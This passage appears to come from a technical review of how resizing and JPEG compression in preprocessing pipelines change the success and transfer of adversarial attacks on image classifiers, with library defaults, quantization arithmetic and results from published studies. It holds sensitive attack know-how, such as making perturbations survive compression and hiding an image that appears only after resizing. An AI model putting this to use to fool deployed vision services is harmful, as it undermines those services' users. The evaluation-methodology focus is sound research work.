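| By a factor of 2 | Alternates every two pixels, aligned | All of it | 1/2 |
| By a factor of 3 | Alternates every pixel | All of it | 1/9 |
| From 299 to 224 | Alternates every pixel | About 1/2 on average | About 1/5 on average |

When a fixed bilinear filter shrinks an image by a factor of 8, it uses just 4 of every 64 pixels. At a factor of 3, it keeps only every third pixel, so a change that alternates at every pixel in the large image still alternates at full strength in the small one. The same weights could therefore be easier to fool behind TensorFlow's default resize than behind PIL's, even though both methods are called "bilinear". Parmar and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an attacker can hide a completely different picture in a large image, and the hidden picture appears only after an aliased resize.

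Parmar and colleagues measured scores for image generators, not attacks on classifiers. The fractions in the table come from the filter weights, and how much they would change a transfer rate depends on how much fine detail the perturbation has. Jiang and Chen provide limited evidence from random resizing inside an attack, where bicubic interpolation, which smooths less, did roughly half as much harm as bilinear.

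The defaults still differ. PyTorch's *Resize*, the function that its classification pipelines use, treats Pillow images and numerical arrays (tensors) differently in older versions. Keras' *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method* leaves antialiasing, the widening of the filter, off unless the user asks for it. Together with the documentation for Pillow, TensorFlow, the numerical library JAX and NVIDIA's DALI data loader, this gives:

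| Function | Antialiasing when shrinking with the bilinear method |
|---|---|
| Pillow *resize* | Always |
| PyTorch *Resize*, Pillow image | Always |
| PyTorch *Resize*, tensor | On by default since torchvision 0.17, off by default before |
| PyTorch *interpolate* | Off by default |
| TensorFlow *tf.image.resize* | Off by default |
| Keras 3 *op_image_resize* (R interface) | Off by default |
| JAX *jax.image.resize* | On by default |
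| NVIDIA DALI *resize* | On by default |

Old code adds further variation, because Pillow before version 2.7.0 computed each new pixel from a fixed 2 by 2 block of old ones. OpenCV's *Geometric Transformations of Images* recommends area interpolation for shrinking, but OpenCV's resize function uses linear interpolation by default.

PyTorch's change to its antialiasing default is especially easy to miss in a transfer test. An evaluator who loads PNG files as Pillow images gets antialiasing in every version. One who passes in-memory tensors through the same *Resize* step gets it only in newer versions, or if they enable it. In older versions, results from tensors and saved files can therefore differ because of the filter, and the evaluator may blame the file format. Pillow also rounds pixel values to whole numbers again when it resizes an ordinary 8-bit image, which doesn't happen with a floating-point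 tensor.

Wu and colleagues write that the new resize function in TensorFlow 1.14 and 2.0 solves their problem. But it wouldn't match Pillow when shrinking from 299 to 224 pixels unless the user turned on antialiasing, which is off by default. Antialiasing is also off by default in PyTorch's *interpolate*, which according to PyTorch matches Pillow for shrinking if antialiasing is on and *align_corners* is off.

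The antialiasing setting has no effect when the pipeline enlarges the image, as TensorFlow's documentation states for its own function. A test that only enlarges 224-pixel images to 256 or 299 therefore avoids this mismatch, but the pipelines may still differ in where they place pixel centres. To catch either problem, an evaluator can load one clean PNG through both pipelines, stop before normalization and subtract the results. If the largest difference exceeds about one level, the pipelines are resizing the image differently.

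## Saving and recompressing as JPEG

Unlike resizing, JPEG compression affects a perturbation differently depending on the photograph under it. The encoder combines pixels within small blocks and then rounds the results, and whether a result rounds up or down depends on both the photograph and the perturbation.

### From pixels to rounded coefficients

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) breaks JPEG encoding into four steps: colour conversion, colour subsampling, a frequency transform and quantization.

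The encoder first turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value,

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

and two colour values, which record how blue and how red the pixel is relative to its brightness. If an attack raises all three channels by 8 levels, only the brightness changes. If it raises red and blue but lowers green, the brightness moves by just 1.4 levels and the colour values by 5.3 and 6.7.

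Most JPEG encoders average the colour values over squares of 2 by 2 pixels. This removes a colour perturbation that alternates at every pixel, even at quality 100.

Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 and applies the discrete cosine transform. For a block with values $f(i,j)$, this gives 64 coefficients,

$$F(u,v) = \tfrac14\, c_u c_v \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} f(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

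where $c_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and every other $c$ is 1. $F(0,0)$ holds the block's average, and $F(7,7)$ measures the finest pattern in both directions. Apart from tiny numerical errors, the transform loses nothing.

The loss comes from the last step. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry $T(u,v)$ from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same entry, so it recovers

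$$T(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{T(u,v)}\right).$$

The entries in JPEG's quantization table are mostly larger for fine patterns, which people see less well. *Feature Distillation* (2018) explains that the quality setting scales the whole table. In libjpeg, which much image software uses, quality 50 leaves the standard table unchanged. Quality 75 halves the entries, 90 cuts them to a fifth, 95 cuts them to a tenth, and 25 doubles them.

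### A checkerboard on a grey block

A checkerboard pattern that raises and lowers alternate pixels of a flat grey block by $e$ levels of brightness has its largest coefficient at $F(7,7)$, about $6.57e$. The entry for that coefficient in the standard brightness table is 99, which becomes 50 at quality 75, 20 at quality 90 and 10 at quality 95. For comparison, the last row of this section's table shows a coarse pattern that raises the left half of the block by 2 levels and lowers the right half by 2. The entries for its largest coefficient are much smaller, at 6, 2 and 1 for the same three qualities.

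| Pattern | Largest coefficient | After quality 75 | After quality 90 | After quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, e = 2 | 13.1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Checkerboard, e = 4 | 26.3 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Checkerboard, e = 8 | 52.5 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Left half up, right half down, e = 2 | 14.5 | 12 | 14 | 14 |

Saving at quality 75 erases the 2-level checkerboard, but saving at quality 90 enlarges it by half. The 8-level checkerboard and the coarse 2-level pattern both survive at quality 75. Whether a perturbation survives therefore depends on the combination of its amplitude, its frequency and the quality setting. It is only approximately true that JPEG removes high frequencies, and a higher quality setting doesn't always leave a stronger perturbation.

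JPEG does distort the 8-level checkerboard, though. At quality 75, only the $F(7,7)$ coefficient survives, and its pattern is strongest in the middle of the block. The decoded pixels there differ from grey by about 12 levels, while those in the corners hardly differ. JPEG can therefore push individual pixels well past the perturbation budget even as it weakens the perturbation overall.

JPEG also erases small patterns most easily in flat blocks, so the perturbation mostly vanishes in smooth areas of the photograph. If a block already has a coefficient of 20 at this frequency, however, the checkerboard can change the result. At quality 75, the clean block's 20 rounds to 0, but adding the 2-level checkerboard raises it to 33.1, which rounds to 50. In textured areas, where the photograph's coefficients are spread over several steps, the checkerboard would change the rounded coefficient by 50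 about a quarter of the time. The perturbation survives there on average, but as occasional large jumps.

### Defaults in common software

Saving a picture "as JPEG" means different things in different programs. Their official documentation gives these defaults, except that Pillow and torchvision leave colour subsampling to the library underneath:

| Function | Quality | Colour subsampling |
|---|---|---|
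| Pillow *save* | 75 | Normally 2 by 2 |
| torchvision *write_jpeg* | 75 | Normally 2 by 2 |
| OpenCV *imwrite* | 95 | 2 by 2 |
| TensorFlow *tf.io.encode_jpeg* | 95 | On |

Switching from OpenCV to Pillow without setting the quality makes the steps in the JPEG quantization table about five times larger. Raising Pillow's quality to 95 reverses this increase but doesn't turn off colour subsampling, which has its own setting.

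### The early studies

The first studies treated JPEG as a possible defence, so they mostly tested whether compression restored the attacked network's correct predictions. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) used one-step FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier that classified 58% of the clean validation images correctly. They then compressed the adversarial images at quality 75 and ran them through the same network.

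| Budget | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 levels | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 levels | 9% | 17% | 16% |

They also tested whether any noise of the same size would restore accuracy. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each 1-level adversarial image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depends on where JPEG makes its changes.

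Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality setting in tests of attacks on small convolutional networks, using CIFAR-10 pictures (32 by 32 pixels) and German traffic signs scaled to 48 by 48. They counted the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Stronger compression lowered attack success at first, but success rose again beyond a certain point. They attribute the rise partly to errors caused by JPEG's own artifacts. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 16 brightness blocks, so heavy compression damages it quickly.

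The minimum-distortion attack DeepFool lost a large part of its success on CIFAR-10 at JPEG quality 100, where every entry in the quantization table is 1. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly changes colour, which subsampling blurs at any quality. That may be right, but rounding could also explain the loss. Bu and colleagues found that rounding pixels to whole numbers was enough to undo most of DeepFool's successes on ImageNet, and Das and colleagues don't say whether their uncompressed images had whole-number pixels. Saving the same images as PNG, then as JPEG at quality 100 with and without subsampling, would distinguish between the two explanations.

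Their study also included a limited transfer test. They retrained the network on JPEG images at nine quality settings, then tested the retrained versions on adversarial images made with the original network. The attack transferred less to versions trained with stronger compression. But each version started from the previous version's weights, so these target models were much more similar to the surrogate than a model with a different architecture would be.

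Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared JPEG with a newer format that uses wavelets and has no 8 by 8 blocks. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images and tested the same network. To compare the formats fairly, they compressed each image to the same PSNR, a measure of similarity to the uncompressed image in decibels, where lower means more distortion. Accuracy, in percent:

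| Compression | FGSM, 5 levels: JPEG | FGSM, 5 levels: JPEG2000 | I-FGSM, 15 levels: JPEG | I-FGSM, 15 levels: JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 22.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 31 dB | 36.9 | 37.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 28 dB | 50.2 | 49.0 | 22.9 | 16.4 |
| 25 dB | 49.9 | 57.7 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| 23 dB | 37.9 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 46.1 |

In both JPEG columns, accuracy again rises and then falls as compression gets stronger. JPEG2000 shows no such clear turning point, and its accuracy under I-FGSM rises all the way. According to the paper's discussion, JPEG did better at equal distortion, but across all four attack settings JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of the 16 comparisons and JPEG in six. At the strongest compression the tools allowed, JPEG2000 gave clearly higher accuracy, 63.4% against 47.5% for 5-level FGSM. However, its files were about half the size, so this comparison varies the amount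 of compression as well as the format.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, ran a finer sweep on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used images from ten easy ImageNet classes and a ten-step I-FGSM attack that took no account of JPEG. These are the accuracies of the attacked networks themselves, in percent:

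| JPEG quality | ResNet-50, 4 levels | ResNet-50, 8 levels | ViT, 4 levels | ViT, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 95 | 34.3 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 75 | 96.1 | 82.4 | 25.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 61.3 | 15.9 |
| 25 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 89.8 | 56.1 |

(The caption for the quality sweep calls the budgets Euclidean, but the numbers match the paper's maximum-change results almost exactly.)

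At Pillow's default quality of 75 and a budget of 8 levels, JPEG undoes most of the attack on the ResNet-50 and almost none of the attack on the transformer. Measuring JPEG's effect on one network is therefore close to useless for predicting its effect on another. The transformer's gradients may produce coarser perturbations, which survive compression better, or the transformer may be fooled even when less of the perturbation remains. Testing the adversarial images made on each network against the other, before and after compression, would help distinguish these explanations. Räber and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of JPEG, so files from an ordinary encoder may give somewhat different results.

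Minimum-distortion attacks fared much worse. The Carlini-Wagner attack left the ResNet-50 with 5.1% accuracy, and compression at quality 25 restored it to 99.6%.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, found that JPEG compression partly restored accuracy on CIFAR-100 images attacked with FGSM. A ResNet-18 classified 23.38% of them correctly before compression and 45.86% after it. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 10.03% for what appears to be the same attack without compression. When they attacked images that were already compressed, accuracy was 8.46%. They argue that compression moves clean images closer to the decision boundary, so a perturbation added afterwards doesn't have to move them as far to cross it. An evaluator who stores the clean images as low-quality JPEGs before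 the attack may therefore get a higher success rate than one who attacks the originals.

Coarse perturbations should survive JPEG better than fine ones, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) found some support for this. It tested attacks that repeatedly query the victim, with a budget of about 25 levels, and counted an image as surviving if compression lowered the victim's confidence in the wrong class by less than 0.05. The survival rate was 18.67% for an attack that blurs its estimated gradients, 15.33% for one that adds large squares, and 2% for SimBA, which changes single pixels.

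But a version of SimBA that works mainly in low frequencies did no better, at 1.33%. It spreads each change over the whole picture, so the changes within any one block may have been so small that rounding removed them. That would fit the worked example, where the outcome doesn't depend on frequency alone. The attacks queried the same model that classified the compressed images, so these aren't transfer rates either.

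An attacker can also plan for the compression, but may not know the victim's quality setting. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, combine a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with a search for a suitable setting, using one query to the victim per image. They compared three versions with full access to the attacked model:

| Attack | Success at quality 70 | Success at quality 80 | Success at quality 90 |
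|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Carlini-Wagner | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With JPEG simulated at one fixed quality | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With the quality search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The fixed version was presumably tuned to quality 80. It loses more than 50 percentage points when the actual quality setting differs by 10, and at quality 90 it does worse than the attack that ignores JPEG, even though quality 90 compresses less. This is the checkerboard problem again, because a coefficient that lands just on the right side of a rounding threshold with one quantization table can land on the wrong side with another. The search nearly removes the loss but nearly doubles the average distortion.

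An attacker who fully knows the compression step can do even better. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report that such attacks reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on JPEG-compressed ImageNet images to 0.24% at a budget of 8 levels.

There is much less direct evidence about transfer. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) applied JPEG at quality 90 to images from transfer attacks on models that outline or locate objects, and found that it had limited impact. Quality 90 is a mild setting and these tasks differ from classification, so the result doesn't rule out a large loss at quality 75, especially for attacks with finer perturbations. The white-box retention figures can't replace direct measurements of transfer, because transfer rates need not fall by the same proportion.

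### An accidental JPEG and a victim that recompresses

The same compression step can be a bug in one transfer test and an essential part of another.

The bug is easy to introduce with ImageNet because its validation files have names ending in *.JPEG*, and Pillow chooses the format from the file name. An evaluator who saves each adversarial image under its original name therefore unintentionally compresses it at quality 75. The resulting transfer rate measures neither transfer between the two networks alone nor success against any real victim. It can also rank attacks incorrectly, since compression weakens attacks with fine or small perturbations more than those with coarse or large ones.

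An evaluator can usually detect JPEG compression by reading the saved pixels back and comparing them with the clean ones, because JPEG errors push some pixels far beyond the perturbation budget. Converting the JPEG files to PNG doesn't remove these errors. The evaluator has to save the original adversarial arrays again in a lossless format, such as the PNG or BMP that Zhu and colleagues describe, so that pixel rounding is the only remaining loss.

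If the victim is a service that recompresses uploads, a test without JPEG will overestimate transfer. The test should include JPEG and match the service's quality, subsampling and order of operations as closely as possible. If the service compresses a large photograph and later shrinks it for the classifier, JPEG may weaken the attack only slightly more than shrinking alone, because shrinking would have removed much of the fine perturbation anyway. If the service shrinks the photograph first, JPEG acts on the perturbation that would otherwise have reached the network. Some victims don't have one fixed setting. *Shield* (2018), a JPEG-based defence, randomly picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each block.

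Accidentally saving an image as JPEG before sending it can also change the effect of the victim service's own compression. The 4-level checkerboard, for example, has a coefficient of 26.3. If the service compresses it once at quality 75, the coefficient becomes 50. If the evaluator has already saved the image at quality 90, the service receives a coefficient of about 20 and rounds it to 0. The extra save makes the service erase a pattern that would have survived in the real attack, even though quality 90 is the gentler setting.

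### Compressing the clean images too

JPEG makes classifiers err on clean images as well. Evans and colleagues list quality 25 as their default and report these ImageNet accuracies without any attack:

| Network | Uncompressed | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.28% | 54.67% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.10% | 66.29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.00% | 70.66% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.83% | 68.67% |

If an evaluator compresses only the adversarial images, an untargeted transfer rate will include many of these ordinary errors as successes. For the ResNet-50, they amount to almost 14 points over all images, which is more than the transfer rate of many weak attacks. The loss of accuracy also differs between victims. In *MissClick*, JPEG at quality 75 lowered clean accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25% on OS-Atlas but only from 88.29% to 87.50% on UGround, another model that locates where to click.

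The error rate on clean images can also change the interpretation of a result. At quality 5, the ResNet-50 in the ten-class test by Räber and colleagues misclassified 7.3% of the adversarial images made with a budget of 8 levels and 6.9% of the clean images. Nearly all the errors on the adversarial images could therefore come from the compression, although the 7.3% alone would suggest that the attack kept some of its effect.

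Leaving out compressed clean images can also make JPEG look less effective at removing perturbations. Dziugaite and colleagues report 48% accuracy on compressed 1-level adversarial images and 58% on clean, uncompressed ones. They found that JPEG also lowered the network's average confidence on clean images, but they don't report accuracy on compressed clean images. If that accuracy were 55%, JPEG itself would account for 3 of the 10 points lost, and the remaining adversarial perturbation for only 7.

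*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes this control, comparing compressed adversarial fakes with equally compressed real photographs. Compression at quality 90 slightly improved the detectors' results under attack, but at stronger settings the damage outweighed the benefit. Das and colleagues found the same turning point in 2017, and running the clean images through the same encoder shows how much of the effect is due to compression itself.

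## Comparing attacks designed around resizing or compression

Soares de Souza and colleagues' attack, when tuned to a single JPEG quality, did better than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack at quality 80 but worse at quality 90. The victim's pipeline can therefore change which of two attacks looks better, as well as how well both do. Attacks that include a resize or compression step in their own calculations may lose a smaller share of their successes than other attacks when the victim does something similar.

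An attack designed around resizing or compression may transfer better than others because its perturbation survives the victim's resizing better, because it exploits features that the surrogate and the victim share, or both. Exploiting shared features would give it an advantage even against a victim that doesn't resize its inputs.

An attack can succeed much more often just because its changes to the image survive compression. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot-control models with an adversarial patch, an altered region of the image. With JPEG compression at quality 50 in front of the model, the ordinary attack succeeded 2% of the time, while a version computed through the compression step succeeded 28.7% of the time. The attack had direct access to the model, so features shared between models can't explain the gain.

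### How Input Diversity works

The best-known attack of this kind is Input Diversity, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They took the random resizing and padding that they had earlier used as a defence and put it inside the attack. Each iteration works like this:

1. With probability 0.5, resize the current adversarial image from 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 329, and place it at a random position in a 330 by 330 frame of zeros. Otherwise, leave it as it is.
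2. Run the surrogate on the result and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 299-pixel image, going back through the padding and the resize.
4. Move each pixel value one level in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to 15 levels.

With $T$ for the random transformation and $\alpha$ for the step size, the update is

$$x'_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'_n} J(T(x'_n), y))\}.$$

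This is I-FGSM with $T$ added, and the same change works for MI-FGSM. The resizing happens only inside the attack, so the finished image is still 299 by 299 and the perturbation budget applies at that size.

The random size limits how far the attack can randomly shift the image. At size 299, the attack doesn't resample the image but can shift it by up to 31 pixels horizontally and vertically, while at size 329 it resamples the image and can shift it by at most one pixel each way.

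With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding Input Diversity to MI-FGSM raised success on Inception v4 from 36.6% to 63.9% and on a ResNet-152 from 27.5% to 47.9%. Success on Inception v3 itself stayed at 99.9%. Adding Input Diversity to the Carlini-Wagner attack raised its success on Inception v4 from 5.7% to 16.8%.

Xie and colleagues had resized all the test images to 299 by 299, and they don't mention any further resizing by the victim models. If there was none, these gains can't come from the adversarial images surviving it. They hypothesize that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, so an image that stays adversarial under small transformations is more likely to fool another network. Training an attack to survive resizing might then be one way to find features that the networks share.

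*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents an attack that combines downsampling at several scales with random changes of position. The paper reports better transfer than earlier attacks that transform their input.

### A ranking reversal in the contest data

Xie and colleagues also tested Input Diversity on defences from the NIPS 2017 contest. They attacked eight networks at once, including an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The second-placed defence, their own, put random resizing and padding in front of an existing adversarially trained network. Success rates, in percent:

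| Attack | Inception-ResNet v2, no defence | Second-placed defence |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.4 | 35.6 |
| I-FGSM with Input Diversity | 90.7 | 58.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 95.4 | 45.7 |
| MI-FGSM with Input Diversity | 92.4 | 69.8 |

I-FGSM ranks first against the undefended network but last against the defence. Adding Input Diversity to MI-FGSM lowers its score by 3 points against the undefended network and raises it by 24 against the defence.

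The paper doesn't report whether the defence used the same weights as the undefended network. If the weights were the same, MI-FGSM kept about 48% of its success rate against random resizing, and MI-FGSM with Input Diversity kept about 76%. That would be strong evidence that Input Diversity helps adversarial examples survive resizing, but in a case that favours it, because the attack and the defence use nearly the same transformation.

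Another test in the paper supports the shared-features explanation. When Xie and colleagues left Inception-ResNet v2 out of the group of networks used to craft the adversarial examples, Input Diversity raised MI-FGSM's success on it from 15.8% to 39.4%. That gain of almost 24 points is about as large as the gain against the defence, even though this network had no random-resizing defence. The undefended network in the table couldn't have shown such a gain, since MI-FGSM already fooled it 95.4% of the time.

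Input Diversity also raised MI-FGSM's success against the other two defences. The increase was from 46.6% to 64.4% against the third-placed defence, which included JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, and from 14.9% to 20.0% against the winner, which used a network to remove noise. The gain in percentage points was largest against the defence that most resembles the attack, but the relative gains were closer, at 53% for that defence, 38% for the third-placed one and 34% for the winner.

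### The Scissors Effect

Whether Input Diversity helps at all depends on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 levels, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one as surrogates. Their version works at 224 pixels and shrinks the image, where the original enlarges it. At every step, it picks a random size between about 201 and 224 pixels, then pads the image back to 224. Success rates for MI-FGSM without and with Input Diversity, in percent:

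| Victim | Ordinary surrogate, without | Ordinary surrogate, with | Adversarially trained surrogate, without | Adversarially trained surrogate, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

Jiang and Chen call this the Scissors Effect, because the two success curves move apart like scissor blades as the attack applies the transformation more often. The average gap between the surrogates shrinks from 32 points to 7. On ConvNeXt-B, the adversarially trained surrogate leads by 18.6 points without Input Diversity and trails by 13.9 with it.

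With a budget of 4 levels, Input Diversity also reverses the overall ranking. The adversarially trained surrogate leads 34.9% to 32.5% without it and trails 32.0% to 47.1% with it. An evaluator who uses Input Diversity with every surrogate could therefore choose the wrong one and overestimate the victims' robustness.

According to an appendix, Inception v3 takes 299-pixel images and the other three victims take 224-pixel images, the size at which the attack runs. The appendix doesn't specify how Jiang and Chen enlarged the images for Inception v3, or whether they applied the other victims' official resize and crop. If those three received the images unchanged, Input Diversity's gain of 13 to 16 points on them with the ordinary surrogate can't have come from surviving a resize.

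The gain on Inception v3 was 14.6 points, so there's no sign of an extra benefit from surviving the enlargement. With the adversarially trained surrogate, Inception v3 had the smallest loss of the four networks, at 5.1 points. Better survival may have offset some of the harm, but Inception v3 may also respond differently from the other networks.

#### Resizing and shifting

Jiang and Chen also tested the two random steps separately. They switched to a version that enlarges the image, because shrinking it is what creates the room to shift it. Average success rates over several pairs of surrogate and victim, in percent:

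| Surrogates | Neither step | Resize only | Shift only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

For adversarially trained surrogates, resizing lowered success by an average of 9.7 points and shifting lowered it by 2.3. For ordinary surrogates, shifting raised success by 8.5 points and resizing raised it by 4.4. Resizing is therefore not the main source of Input Diversity's gains.

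The direction of the resize also matters. On the same adversarially trained surrogates and victims, the full enlarging version caused a drop of 14.2 points and the shrinking version a drop of 9.1. A paper that reports only that it used "Input Diversity" therefore omits a setting that can change the result by several points.

Jiang and Chen argue that an ordinary network's gradient is noisy, changing a lot when the pixels change slightly, and that averaging over transformed copies removes some of the noise. An adversarially trained network's gradient is usually steady already, so averaging has little noise to remove, but resizing still distorts the gradient's direction.

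Jiang and Chen's measurements on 15 surrogates mostly fit this explanation, which they treat as only a possibility. Averaging over transformed copies made the attack direction less variable for all six ordinary networks and more variable for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. The exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8 levels. Its attack direction became less variable, yet Input Diversity still reduced its transfer to Swin-B by 6.6 points.

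#### Smaller images and other limits

The effect is weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, with the transformation applied half the time, four ordinary surrogates gained between 2.1 and 3.9 points, and two adversarially trained ones lost 3.6 and 4.3. When the attack always applied the transformation, an ordinary ResNet-18 gained half a point, while the two adversarially trained networks lost 7 to 8. On CIFAR-100, at the default resize setting, all seven surrogates changed by between -0.1 and +1.5 points.

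The difference between the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results may come from how the victims were trained rather than from image size. The CIFAR-100 victims were all adversarially trained, while the ImageNet victims in the main test were all ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, too, the harm from Input Diversity disappeared on an adversarially trained victim.

Anyone repeating the CIFAR tests also has to check the normalization. Of the ordinary CIFAR models that Jiang and Chen trained, the four CIFAR-10 models normalize their own input, but the CIFAR-100 model needs the user's code to do it, according to the models' download page, *Scissors Effect*.

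Jiang and Chen limit their claim to surrogates trained to resist maximum-change perturbations. They didn't test surrogates trained against Euclidean perturbations, or attacks on several surrogates at once.

#### The same attack in two libraries

The software also makes a large difference. MI-FGSM transferred from the adversarially trained surrogate to Swin-B with 68.6% success in the Torchattacks library and 42.2% in TransferAttack. Input Diversity lowered success by 13.1 points in Torchattacks and 1.7 points in TransferAttack. The libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and input preprocessing, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the pipeline. Jiang and Chen warn against comparing absolute success rates between the libraries.

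TransferAttack added Input Diversity to ten attacks. This lowered the success rates of all ten when the surrogate was adversarially trained, and raised those of nine when the surrogate was an ordinary one. With the adversarially trained surrogate, SIA fell from first place to fifth against Swin-B, but the new top five are within 1.6 percentage points of one another, so their exact order means little. SSA's fall from sixth to last is much clearer, as its success rate dropped from 41.8% to 26.2%.

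### Images that become adversarial after preprocessing

Testing an attack without the victim's preprocessing can also make it look weaker than it is. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, made images that many classifiers label correctly until the victim's pipeline scales them or compresses them as JPEG, which makes them adversarial.

The perturbation budget was 16 levels. Before preprocessing, ordinary classifiers labelled more than 63% of the adversarial images correctly on average, and adversarially trained ones more than 84%. After scaling and compression, the attack's average success rate against a group of robust models was 96.3%. The groups of models weren't identical, so the figures don't give an exact before-and-after comparison for each model. Still, testing these images without preprocessing on an adversarially trained network would suggest a success rate of roughly 16%, even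 though the attack could nearly always fool a service that preprocesses uploads.

Zou and colleagues state that their images become adversarial only if the victim model scales or compresses them. The model usually does one or the other, because the images are 448 by 448 pixels by default and many classifiers take 224 by 224. The images' harmless-looking original state therefore matters mainly when a tool screens the full-size image or an evaluator skips the resize.

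Zou and colleagues report a 13.5% lead over the best existing attack on robust models. However, they define success using their own images after preprocessing and the competing attacks' images without it, so the comparison seems to mix two pipelines. Applying the same scaling and compression to every attack's images, and to the clean images, would show how much of the lead comes from the attack.

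In *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2024) compute one perturbation that makes a classifier give different wrong answers at different image scales or JPEG qualities. It can also leave the answer correct when the image is not transformed. Their work predates the images that Zou and colleagues present as the first camouflaged adversarial examples.

Tan and colleagues used direct access to a ResNet-50 to alter images by at most 8 levels, so that the network would give a chosen wrong class at each of three JPEG qualities, around 20, 50 and 80. It gave the chosen class for 87.7%, 96.2% and 98.4% of images respectively. They also report that such images transfer to other models, and that their effect there still depends on the transformation.

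A targeted test of these images has to count the class assigned to the preprocessing that the evaluator applies. If an evaluator compresses the images at quality 80 but counts the class assigned to quality 20, the success rate will be close to zero even though the attack works as designed.

### A two-by-two comparison

Random resizing may help an attack transfer by making the perturbation more likely to survive the victim's resizing, or by making it rely more on features that the surrogate and victim share. To separate these effects, an evaluator can run the attack with and without random resizing, and test both sets of images on one victim with and without its own resizing. The surrogate, perturbation budget, number of steps and clean images stay the same.

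In these invented examples, each pair gives the result for the plain attack first and for the attack with random resizing second:

| Success, victim doesn't resize | Success, victim resizes | Share of successes kept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60% | 30%, 45% | 75%, 75% | Shared features |
| 40%, 40% | 20%, 32% | 50%, 80% | Better survival |
| 40%, 60% | 20%, 48% | 50%, 80% | Both |
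| 60%, 50% | 30%, 40% | 50%, 80% | Random resizing weakens the attack but helps it survive, so the ranking reverses |
| 40%, 60% | 32%, 24% | 80%, 40% | Random resizing helps only if the victim doesn't resize, so the ranking reverses |

Comparing gains in percentage points can be misleading. In the first row, the advantage of random resizing shrinks from 20 points to 15, although both attacks keep the same share of their successes. The table's figures also depend on the assumption that the victim's resizing creates no new successes. Tracking each image through both conditions would make this assumption unnecessary.

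The comparison is easiest when the victim's native resolution matches the size at which the attack runs. With 224-pixel images, one condition passes the array straight to the network, and the other can enlarge the image to 256 pixels and shrink it back to 224. Real pipelines don't resample an image twice like this, but doing so avoids losing the border to a crop. As before, only images that the victim classifies correctly in both conditions before the attack should count.

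The evaluator should repeat the test with an adversarially trained surrogate because of the Scissors Effect. Jiang and Chen found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks have less fine detail, so the victim's resizing should remove less of the perturbation. Random resizing inside the attack would then have less loss to prevent, and it might lower success in both conditions.

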